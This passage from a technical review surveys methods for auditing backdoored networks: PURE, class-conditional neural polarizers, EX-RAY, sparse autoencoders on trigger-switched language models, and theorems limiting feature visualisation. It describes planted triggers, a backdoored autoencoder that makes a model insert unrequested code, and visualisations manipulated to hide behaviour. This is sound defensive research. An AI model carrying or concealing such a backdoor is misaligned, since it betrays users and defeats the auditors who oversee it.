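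They scored the splits with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP turns each crop into a list of numbers, and similar crops get similar lists. In a good split, the lists are close together within a cluster and far apart between clusters. By this measure, PURE did better than clustering by activations in all three networks, for any number of clusters from two to five. It did almost as well as clustering the crops directly with DINOv2, another image model, which uses only how the crops look.

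CLIP is an imperfect test here because its measure of similarity between crops may differ from the network's. For example, one neuron seems to respond to triangular shapes, including dogs' ears and the sails of toy windmills. CLIP separates the dogs from the windmills, but the network may be using a single feature for both. Dreyer and colleagues call for tests in controlled settings but did not test a backdoored network, which would provide such a setting because the experimenter knows which images contain the trigger.

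### When the top hundred images contain no trigger

If the auditor's images are all clean, the fish detector is close to zero on all of them. PURE would still divide the albatross neuron's top 100 images into two clusters, perhaps birds in flight and birds on water, and the result would look like a successful separation.

Adding triggered images to the collection may not be enough. If the fish excites the neuron less than the 100 most exciting albatross photographs do, no triggered image will reach the top 100. If it excites the neuron more, enough triggered images could fill all 100 places and leave out the bird. Sampling images across the neuron's whole range of activity would reduce this problem. Multifaceted feature visualisation avoids the problem for class neurons by using every training photograph of the class.

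PURE could still help an auditor pick a triggered photograph out of a large collection. Step 5 would assign the photograph to the nearest bird cluster, but its list of contributions would be far from both centres, so the auditor could treat an unusual distance as a warning.

### Filtering the trigger out

A defence can also try to remove the trigger's effect without identifying the trigger. *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats the activations for a triggered picture as a mixture of trigger features and ordinary ones. For a dog with the fish emoji, the aim is to remove the emoji's features and keep the dog's. The method inserts one new layer near the end of the network and keeps all the original weights fixed. This layer is called a *neural polarizer*, after the filters that block some light waves and let others through. In its basic form, it recombines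 the existing feature maps linearly.

The defender has clean pictures but knows neither the trigger nor the attacker's label. For each clean picture x with correct label y, the basic method therefore chooses the most likely wrong label y′ and searches for a small change δ to the pixels that makes the network answer y′. This change stands in for the trigger. The method then adjusts the new layer to minimise

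−λ₁ log s_y(x) − λ₂ log(1 − s_y′(x + δ)) − λ₃[log s_y(x + δ) + log(1 − max s_k(x + δ))]

where s_c is the probability that the network, including the new layer, gives to class c, and the maximum is over all wrong classes k. The first term keeps clean pictures correct. The second lowers the probability of y′ for the altered picture, and the third restores the correct answer. The method alternates between finding new changes and adjusting the layer.

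The defence works poorly if y′ is not the attacker's label. In a test with one attack, it failed when the researchers deliberately used wrong labels and worked consistently when they used the right one. The class-conditional version avoids guessing by training the filter for every class as a possible target. It then runs each new picture through the network twice, first using the original network. If a trigger is present and the attack works, the first pass returns the attacker's label, which determines how the filter behaves in the second pass.

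Zhu and colleagues built three versions, and the best overall uses the first answer to adjust how strongly each feature map passes through. On CIFAR-10, this version reduced the average success rate of ten attacks from 93.6% to below 1%, while Fine-Pruning reduced it to 13.1% and adversarial neuron pruning to 37.2%. The repair used 5% of the training set, or 2,500 clean pictures. With only 50 pictures, the average success rate over seven of the attacks was 3.5%, but clean accuracy fell from about 93% to 88.9%.

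Some direct evidence suggests that the layer separates the two kinds of feature. The researchers found the main direction of the activations for clean pictures and the main direction for triggered ones. After the new layer, the activations for triggered pictures lay mostly along the clean direction and only weakly along the triggered one.

They also prove that training the filter minimises an upper bound on the attack's success. The proof assumes that the trigger changes the image by no more than the limit on δ. That limit, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 6 for Tiny ImageNet. A 64 × 64 pixel emoji has 12,288 colour values. If it changes each by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the trigger's size is about 33 by the same measure. The proof would therefore not cover the fish with limits like these, though the filter might still work on it.

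As with repair by pruning, the average accuracy could hide damage to the target class. The network classifies a real albatross as "albatross" on the first pass, so it filters the image just as it filters a dog with the fish emoji. If the filter also removes some of the bird's features, accuracy would drop mostly on albatrosses.

The same layer can detect triggered pictures. A picture is suspicious if the network's output differs with and without the layer. Across eight attacks, this test caught 99.7% of triggered pictures and wrongly flagged 5.5% of clean ones. The best of the four rival detectors caught 79.7% and wrongly flagged 8.3%.

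This test could supply the triggered photograph that SPADE needs. A company could run the test on incoming photographs and make traces for the flagged ones. But if 10 photographs in 10,000 carried the trigger, the test would also flag about 550 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of the traces would be of real attacks. The faster solver makes pruning for that many photographs practical, but someone would still have to look through them.

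### Telling planted triggers from natural ones

A search for an unknown trigger may find a pattern that produces "albatross" through the bird detector instead of the fish detector. Such *natural triggers* exist in networks that nobody has attacked. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) pasted a small patch with the eyes and beak of a junco, a kind of sparrow, onto photographs of hummingbirds. A clean ImageNet network misclassified 78% of these photographs as juncos.

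EX-RAY takes a pattern that another scanner has found and checks whether it works through features that normally distinguish the two classes. The "victim" class V is the one whose pictures change label, and T is the target class. The method splits the network at a late layer, with g the part up to that layer and h the rest. It looks for a *mask* M, which has a number between 0 and 1 for each feature map, such that swapping the marked feature maps between a picture v and a picture t also swaps the answers:

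h(M·g(v) + (1 − M)·g(t)) = V

h((1 − M)·g(v) + M·g(t)) = T

Many masks satisfy this, including one that swaps everything, so the method searches for the smallest. It finds one mask, M₁, for clean pictures of the two classes, and another, M₂, for clean victim pictures and the same pictures with the pattern added. The pattern counts as natural if the masks overlap enough:

Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β · min(ΣM₁, ΣM₂)

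where β is a threshold between 0 and 1. The method also accepts a pattern as natural if each mask can do the other's job, even if they overlap little. If every pattern found in a network is natural, the network counts as clean.

For dogs and albatrosses, M₁ might mark the dog and bird detectors. Adding the fish emoji to a dog changes the answer through the fish detector, so M₂ would mark only that detector. The masks don't overlap, so the trigger counts as planted. A patch showing an albatross's head would work through the bird detector, so it would count as natural.

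The swap has to work in both directions because a pattern can also change the answer by hiding part of the original object. A patch over a dog's face may produce "albatross" by weakening the dog features, without adding any bird features. A one-way test identifies only the features that change the answer from dog to albatross. These could differ between the patch and real albatrosses, which would make the test wrongly report a backdoor. On one set of 828 networks, the two-way test was right 88.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% and 82.4% for the two one-way versions.

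The next table shows results for networks from the TrojAI contests, most of which classify artificial road signs. The ABS scanner was set to catch nearly all backdoors, so it also raised many false alarms. Polygon triggers are small coloured shapes, and filter triggers change the colours of the whole picture.

| Contest round and trigger | Backdoored / clean networks | Found by ABS | False alarms | Found with EX-RAY | False alarms with EX-RAY |
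|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, polygon | 276 / 552 | 254 | 218 | 198 | 19 |
| 2, filter | 276 / 552 | 260 | 293 | 204 | 32 |
| 3, polygon | 252 / 504 | 235 | 208 | 200 | 46 |
| 3, filter | 252 / 504 | 213 | 334 | 149 | 39 |
| 4, polygon | 143 / 504 | 137 | 355 | 105 | 53 |
| 4, filter | 361 / 504 | 331 | 376 | 242 | 46 |

EX-RAY removes most of the false alarms but also 15% to 30% of the real detections. On the contest's hidden test networks, it raised the AUC for detecting backdoored networks from between 0.55 and 0.82 to about 0.90 in all three rounds. The results for filters are notable because people almost never recognised style triggers from synthesised pictures, whereas EX-RAY compares features inside the network and doesn't need a person to recognise the trigger.

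The published version, *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (2022), tests larger triggers, including ones made from ordinary objects or people. In one face recogniser, adding Barbara Bush to a photograph of George H. W. Bush changes the output to George W. Bush. On such attacks, EX-RAY classified 80–88% of networks correctly, compared with 50–70% for existing scanners.

EX-RAY fails when trigger and target look alike. Liu, Shen and colleagues describe a backdoor with a red polygon as its trigger, in a network where victim and target differ strongly in border colour, red or white. EX-RAY classified the polygon as natural. In the 2022 version, they deliberately used part of a dog picture as the trigger for "dog". With the largest patch, EX-RAY detected only half of the backdoored networks. However, the same patch also changed 70% of the answers in clean networks, so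 it is debatable whether there was much of a backdoor to detect.

EX-RAY's masks might also help with visualisation. Choosing inner neurons by their effect on clean photographs tends to miss the fish detector. Feature maps that M₂ marks and M₁ does not are much better candidates, because they matter for the suspected trigger but not for real albatrosses. An auditor could visualise them using a few clean photographs of each class, without knowing the trigger. However, this depends on the scanner finding a pattern that works through the real backdoor, which it may not do.

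### Replacing neurons with features

All these methods work with the network's own neurons or feature maps. If one inner neuron responds to both white feathers and cartoon scales, masking it affects both. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to avoid this by describing a layer in different terms. It is a small extra network that turns the layer's activations x into a much longer list of features h, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations as

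x̂ = b + Σ h_j d_j

where h_j is the strength of feature j, d_j its direction (a fixed pattern across the layer's neurons) and b a constant. In the standard form, which *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) sets out, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

so the features have to reproduce the activations while few are active at once. Feathers and scales can then have separate directions even if they share neurons. Unlike a SPADE trace, one autoencoder serves for every input.

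The most detailed tests on backdoors come from language models. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models that switch from English to French after one sequence of three Latin words, and to German after another. They trained autoencoders at different points in the models and looked for features that were active at the end of the trigger but not in translation requests or ordinary text. They tested whether removing those features stopped the switch and whether adding them to clean prompts caused it.

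Many features detected the trigger almost perfectly without controlling the switch. In the model with eight billion weights, one feature in the attention output was active on every triggered prompt and on no others. Adding it produced French only 1% of the time, and removing the features selected from the attention output had no effect. The useful features were in the *residual stream*, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Removing the selected features there cut the rate of French from 82% to 3%, and adding one of them to clean prompts produced French 89% of the time. For German, removal cut the rate from 92% to zero, but adding a feature almost never produced German.

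A likely reason for the difference is that the attention output is only one contribution to the total, and the trigger's signal may already have arrived from earlier layers. Similarly, a clear picture of a fish shows that a neuron in an image classifier detects the emoji, but the answer "albatross" might depend on something else.

The researchers also trained autoencoders on text without the trigger, to imitate an audit in which nobody knows the trigger. At one layer, these autoencoders still produced features that could switch clean prompts to French or German more than 90% of the time. But when the model ran on activations rebuilt by the autoencoders, the French trigger worked only 16% of the time and the German one never worked. The autoencoders had lost the backdoor, as a SPADE trace made from a clean photograph can. The experiment only partly imitated such an audit, because the researchers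 still used triggered prompts to select and score the features.

In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured how often backdoor features are mixed. They ran clean and triggered text through both a clean and a poisoned model, then sorted the 60 features that contributed most to the change of answer. In a news classifier with relabelled training examples, 27 to 35 features were active mainly when the poisoned model received the trigger, and 9 to 13 were mixed. With clean-label attacks, which keep the original labels, 10 to 16 were specific to the trigger and 23 to 26 were mixed. In the poisoned model, one mixed feature had an average activation of about 28 on clean text and 53 on triggered text.

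The count of mixed features is probably too high, because any feature that fails the tests for the other three categories is counted as mixed. The same rule applied to both kinds of attack, though, so the difference between them is still informative. If that difference holds for images, the albatross backdoor should be among the easier ones to separate, because the attacker relabelled the pictures. Zeng and colleagues also reset suspicious features to normal values while the model ran, which reduced attack success to at most 10.8% in most relabelled settings and at most 15.4% in most clean-label ones.

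An auditor should be careful about where an autoencoder comes from. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) altered only the part of an autoencoder that rebuilds the activations. When they inserted the altered autoencoder into an unmodified language model, the model added unrequested code to its answers.

### What each method needs

The last column covers only the tests described here. "Triggered input" means one that carries the real trigger.

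| Method | Triggered input | Other data | Training | What it separates | Tested on backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPADE | Yes, to show the trigger | None for a trace; example images for tuning | None | Connections one image uses from the rest | Yes, image classifiers |
| Multifaceted feature visualisation | Yes, among the clustered images | Training images of the class | None | Groups of images that excite a neuron | No |
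| PURE | Yes, among the top 100 images | A large image collection | None | Circuits that drive a neuron | No |
| Neural polarizer | No | 50 to 2,500 clean images in the CIFAR-10 tests | One added layer | Trigger features from the rest of the picture | Yes, ten attacks |
| EX-RAY | No, but a pattern from a scanner | A few clean images per class | None, only a search for masks | Planted triggers from natural ones | Yes, thousands of networks |
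| Sparse autoencoders | Yes, to select the features | A large sample of ordinary inputs | One autoencoder per point examined | Directions in a layer's activations | Yes, language models |

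## What theory and sanity checks say about feature visualisation

An auditor who obtains a clear picture of a bird or a fish still has to decide what it implies about the network, because the search that produced it only looked for a high score. The network may reach that score by a different internal route from the one it uses for photographs, and Geirhos and colleagues compared the two routes in an experiment. The highest-scoring image may also be a poor guide to how the neuron responds to other images, and they proved how little can be inferred from it.

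### Comparing visualisations with photographs

If a visualisation of "cat" explains how a network processes photographs of cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons as those photographs across the layers. Geirhos and colleagues tested this in InceptionV1, using class neurons because it is clear what each one should respond to.

They picked ten classes at random and made ten visualisations of each with the standard 2017 method, which SPADE also uses. For every layer, they listed the activations that an image causes and compared the lists for two images using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if both images rank the layer's activations in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They then put the results on a common scale:

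similarity = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

Here r_vis is the average correlation between visualisations and photographs of the same class, r_same the average between two photographs of the same class, and r_diff the average between photographs of different classes. A value of 1 means that a cat visualisation resembles cat photographs as much as cat photographs resemble each other, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph of a pizza does.

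The similarity stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of correlation gave the same result.

Low similarity in the earliest layers may be harmless, since these layers respond to edges and textures, and a good drawing of a cat can differ from a photograph in both. Low similarity in the middle layers is more worrying because they respond to parts of objects, such as paws, which a visualisation of a cat should share with a photograph of one. The rise near the end is weak reassurance because the search increases the class score, which is bound to make activations in the layers just before the class neuron more alike. Geirhos and colleagues add that similar activations in late layers can still result from different paths through the network.

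One possible explanation is that the network treats any unfamiliar image differently. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated r_same and r_diff with two other collections, one of new photographs of the ImageNet classes and one of objects outside those classes. In both, photographs of the same class resembled each other more than visualisations resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore doesn't seem enough to explain the failure. However, the comparison isn't quite fair, because it pairs unfamiliar photographs with each other, while visualisations are paired with familiar photographs. Visualisations may also be much further from ordinary photographs than either collection is.

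The experiment covers ten classes, one network and one way of making pictures. Geirhos and colleagues note that other networks might give different results.

### Why passing is not enough

Failing the check is evidence that a visualisation misrepresents how the network processes photographs, but a visualisation can pass and still mislead. Geirhos and colleagues describe a neuron that responds only to grass, in a network trained on photographs where every cow is on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check, and the viewer would wrongly conclude that the neuron detects cows.

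The albatross neuron poses a similar problem. A lifelike picture of the bird would activate the same neurons as clean albatross photographs, so it would easily pass a comparison with them even though it leaves out the fish. An accurate picture of the fish emoji would probably fail the same comparison, because it activates the fish detectors instead of the bird detectors. To judge the fish picture fairly, the auditor would need photographs that contain the trigger, which an auditor searching blindly does not have.

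### Two neurons with the same picture

Suppose that two backdoored networks each have an albatross neuron with activations between 0 and 1:

| Image | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 0 |
| Trigger | 1 | 1 |
| Real albatross | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Even a perfect search returns the trigger for both neurons. If the auditor also searches for the image with the lowest activation, the result is the blank image for both. The auditor therefore has the same information about both neurons and has to make the same guess, g, about a real albatross. The errors are |0.9 − g| and |0.1 − g|, which add up to at least 0.8, so the guess is wrong by at least 0.4 for one of the neurons. The safest guess is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.4 for both.

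The difference matters for repair because removing the first neuron would also remove a strong response to albatrosses, while the second is little more than a trigger detector.

An auditor is more likely to face the reverse situation, in which both neurons peak on an albatross but one gives 0.9 for the trigger, a fish, and the other gives 0.1. Both visualisations then show a bird, so the auditor can't tell from them which network responds strongly to the fish.

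Geirhos and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Let f(x) be a neuron's activation for image x, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An ideal visualisation provides the images x_max and x_min where f is highest and lowest, and the values f_max and f_min there. A *decoder* D is any rule that predicts f(x) for every possible image from these two images and two values. ‖f − D‖ is the largest error in D's predictions over all images.

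**Proposition 1.** There is a decoder for which, whatever the function f,

‖f − D‖ ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

This decoder always guesses the midpoint between f_max and f_min. It needs the two values but ignores both pictures.

**Theorem 1.** For every decoder and every neural network function f, there is another neural network function f′ with the same x_max, x_min, f_max and f_min, for which

‖f′ − D‖ ≥ (f_max − f_min)/2

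No way of reading the pictures, however clever, is therefore guaranteed to beat guessing the midpoint.

**Theorem 2** concerns the easier task of deciding whether f(x) is closer to f_max or to f_min. Unless f is constant, there is again an f′ with the same visualisation for which the decoder gets this wrong on some image.

The proof uses two simple functions along a line from x_min to x_max. One stays at its lowest value until halfway and then climbs steadily to its highest. The other climbs to its highest value by halfway and then stays there. At the halfway point they differ by the full range, so any single prediction is wrong by at least half the range for one of them. Both functions are piecewise linear, so a large enough ReLU network can reproduce them exactly. Each is also the best possible solution to some training problem, so knowing that the network was trained well doesn't help.

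### When a picture is enough

Prediction becomes possible if the auditor already knows enough about the kind of function. Geirhos and colleagues work through a series of assumptions:

| What the auditor knows about f | Can they predict f(x), at least approximately? | Can they tell whether f(x) is nearer the top or the bottom? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
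| It is a network trained to minimise its average error | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit L | No | Only if L is small |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (bowl-shaped) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a straight line in one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

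"No" means that there is no guarantee, though some predictions may still be correct. For convex functions, the guaranteed minimum error is a quarter of the range instead of half, because the graph of a convex function never rises above the straight line between two of its points.

The limit on slope looks the most promising for real networks, since it stops the activation from changing much between similar images. But if f runs from 0 to 1 and x_max and x_min differ by the full range of pixel values, the impossibility result holds for any L of 2 or more. Adversarial changes of about 4/255 of the range per pixel can often take an ordinary classifier's class probability from near 0 to near 1, which would put L at about 60 or more.

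It may seem surprising that weighted sums are on the "No" side. Take the simplified albatross neuron, with inputs B for the bird and F for the fish, both between 0 and 1. The functions 0.9B + 0.1F and 0.1B + 0.9F are both highest when bird and fish are complete and lowest when both are absent, so they have identical visualisations. For a bird alone, they give 0.9 and 0.1. (In their proof, Geirhos and colleagues treat any weighted sum of two inputs that is lowest at (0, 0) as fully recoverable, which these two functions contradict. The theorem still holds, and prediction fails in more cases than they count.)

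Regularisation can solve the problem for weighted sums. If the search maximises the neuron's activation minus λ times the sum of the squared inputs, and λ is large enough to keep the result within range, the best input is proportional to the weights. The best input for the first function is then nine parts bird to one part fish, and for the second it is the reverse. Geirhos and colleagues mention this possibility only for weighted sums, and the functions that image classifiers compute are far more complicated.

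Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether neurons that behave more like weighted sums are easier for people to interpret. For 84 units of InceptionV1, they started from highly activating photographs, raised the activation further, and measured the angle between the gradients at successive steps. Units with smaller angles had better interpretability scores in an earlier human study (correlation −0.36). But this held only for the first few steps, and a second measure, based on the whole path, showed no relationship (0.02). They call the evidence preliminary.

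### Worst cases and typical networks

The theorems concern guarantees, so a single badly predicted image counts as a failure, even if the visualisation allows good predictions for 99% of photographs. Geirhos and colleagues say that similar results hold for average errors, with constants that depend on the number of inputs. A standard ImageNet picture has about 150,000 colour values, so those constants could be too small to matter in practice.

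They argue that their counterexamples are simple functions, which training could plausibly produce. How often training produces them is an open problem, and they say solving it would require a much better understanding of what networks learn from realistic data.

Borowski and colleagues found that people make useful predictions from visualisations. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because for every neuron that people read correctly there is a possible neuron with the same visualisation that they would misread. But these misleading neurons only matter if they occur. If training on ordinary photographs nearly always produces bird neurons that respond to most birds, a visualisation of a bird is good evidence of what the neuron responds to, even without a guarantee.

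That defence is much weaker for a backdoored network, because the attacker helps choose the function. The attacker trains for a neuron that peaks on albatrosses and also responds strongly to something the auditor will never see, which would be a rare accident in a network without a backdoor. The network's maker can also change the visualisations themselves. In one of the networks that Geirhos and colleagues manipulated, this lowered accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues leave for future work whether SPADE can overcome this.

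A positive finding still has value despite the theorems, because it can be checked. A visualisation is an image, so anyone can run it through the dense model and read off the activation. If the picture contains a fish and the albatross score is high, the network does respond to that picture, and the auditor can paste the fish onto photographs to see whether it has the same effect there. The theorems do undermine the conclusion that a neuron whose picture shows only a bird responds only to birds.

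### Adding a sample

Sample-aware pruning gives the auditor more to work with than the theorems assume. The auditor has the photograph itself and visualises a different function for each photograph, because each trace is a different network. Geirhos and colleagues don't consider this case, so any conclusion about it is an inference from their argument.

The theorems also apply to the trace, since it is a neural network. Its visualisation doesn't determine how it responds to other images, let alone how the dense model does.

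Knowing the whole trace would not be enough either. Suppose one network has a normal albatross neuron, S = B, and another has a backdoored one, S = B + 2F. The auditor traces each neuron from the same clean albatross photograph. If the fish detector outputs exactly zero on every altered copy, pruning can remove its connection without changing S on those copies. Both traces are then S = B, and both visualisations show a bird. For the emoji alone, with F = 1, the dense neurons output 0 and 2, so any single prediction from the shared trace is wrong by at least 1 for one of them. More clean photographs don't help if none of them activates the fish detector.

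When the photograph does contain the trigger, the auditor only wants to know which part of it is responsible for the answer. That question concerns one image and its close variants, where pruning was meant to preserve the network's behaviour. The theorems concern predictions for every possible image, so they don't rule out a correct local explanation. Such an explanation still isn't guaranteed, because the search for a visualisation can end far from the photograph, where the trace and the dense model may give different outputs. In the two-circle experiment, pruning revealed the smaller circle only because someone had chosen a point inside it.

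If the slope limit L is known, running the network on a sample image also guarantees a range for the activation on similar images, without any visualisation. An image that differs from the sample by at most r in every pixel value has an activation within L × r of the sample's. With activations between 0 and 1, this beats guessing the midpoint only if L × r is below 0.5. For L = 60, r has to be below 1/120, or about two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so the guarantee is useful only for images that look almost identical to the sample.

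The sanity check would be a more practical test of SPADE. It would involve synthesising a picture of the albatross neuron from a triggered photograph's trace, running it through the dense model, and comparing the activations in each layer with those for other triggered photographs. The dense model is essential because the picture might activate connections that pruning had removed. A picture from a clean photograph's trace would need the same comparison with clean albatross photographs. If each picture's activations closely matched only those for its own kind of photograph, this would be good evidence that the traces had found routes the dense model uses.

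### Later methods and the check

Geirhos and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new visualisation method should run the check. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) reports a version of it. The method starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise and looks for the image x that maximises

f(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where f is the activation of the chosen neuron and h lists the activations in an earlier layer. The second term keeps the network's processing of the new image close to its processing of the photograph. Like SPADE, the method explains one image at a time, but it leaves the network unpruned.

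Conventional visualisations again did badly on the check. Averaged over the layers, the new pictures resembled photographs of their class more closely than those photographs resembled each other. Some of this similarity is expected, because the search starts from a photograph and the penalty penalises moving away from it. However, a very large λ gave high similarity in early layers but lower similarity in later ones, and moderate values worked best, so copying the starting photograph can't explain the whole result.

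The gain for people was much smaller. Participants chose which of two images would strongly activate a feature, and were right 58.4% of the time with the new pictures, 55.9% with highly activating photographs and 50.3% with no explanation. Each figure has a standard error of about five points, although a test across features gave p = 0.021. Pictures can evidently score very well on the check without helping people much to predict what a neuron does.

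The method can also add things that were not in the photograph. When the researchers used it to raise the "school bus" score of an iguana photograph, the image changed so much that a viewer might have concluded the network had detected something bus-like in the iguana. They therefore show the changes only where a saliency map, scaled across many images, marks the original photograph as relevant. For the albatross neuron, a clean photograph would probably produce a more pronounced bird and a triggered one a more pronounced fish. A blind auditor would have the same difficulty as with SPADE.

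VITAL, the 2025 method by Görgün and colleagues, would probably do well on the check, since its search directly optimises for activations like those of real photographs. Görgün and colleagues instead tested whether classifiers recognised the pictures. ResNet50 assigned the intended class to 99.9% of the VITAL pictures but only 21.3% of those made with the 2017 method, even though the 2017 method's search had raised the score for that class. CLIP, a separate model, recognised 66.6% of the VITAL pictures and 6.7% of the 2017 ones, compared with 69.1% of real photographs.

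Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, stop looking for a single best image. They start from the distribution of natural images, p(x), and shift it towards images that excite the chosen feature:

q(x) = p(x)·exp(β s(x)) / Z

Here s(x) is the feature's activation, β controls the strength of the shift, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This distribution has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the distribution of natural images of any with the same average activation. Zhou and colleagues sample from it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and test the method on features of the vision model DINOv3.

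This avoids the main weakness the theorems rely on. If p and q were known exactly, one could compute s(x) for every natural image, up to a constant, from log(q(x)/p(x)). The two neurons that peak on the trigger would also produce different samples. With β = 5, relative to images with an activation of 0, albatross photographs become 90 times more common for the first neuron but only 1.6 times more common for the second. In practice, people see a limited number of samples, and the generator only approximates p.

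An artificial trigger could still be missed because it hardly ever occurs in natural images. If photographs with the fish emoji were a billion times rarer than photographs of albatrosses, then with β = 5 they would still be about 11 million times rarer in the samples for the second neuron, although it responds ten times as strongly to the trigger as to the bird. Increasing β would eventually make the fish appear in the samples, but it would also move them away from natural images and back towards the single highest-scoring image.
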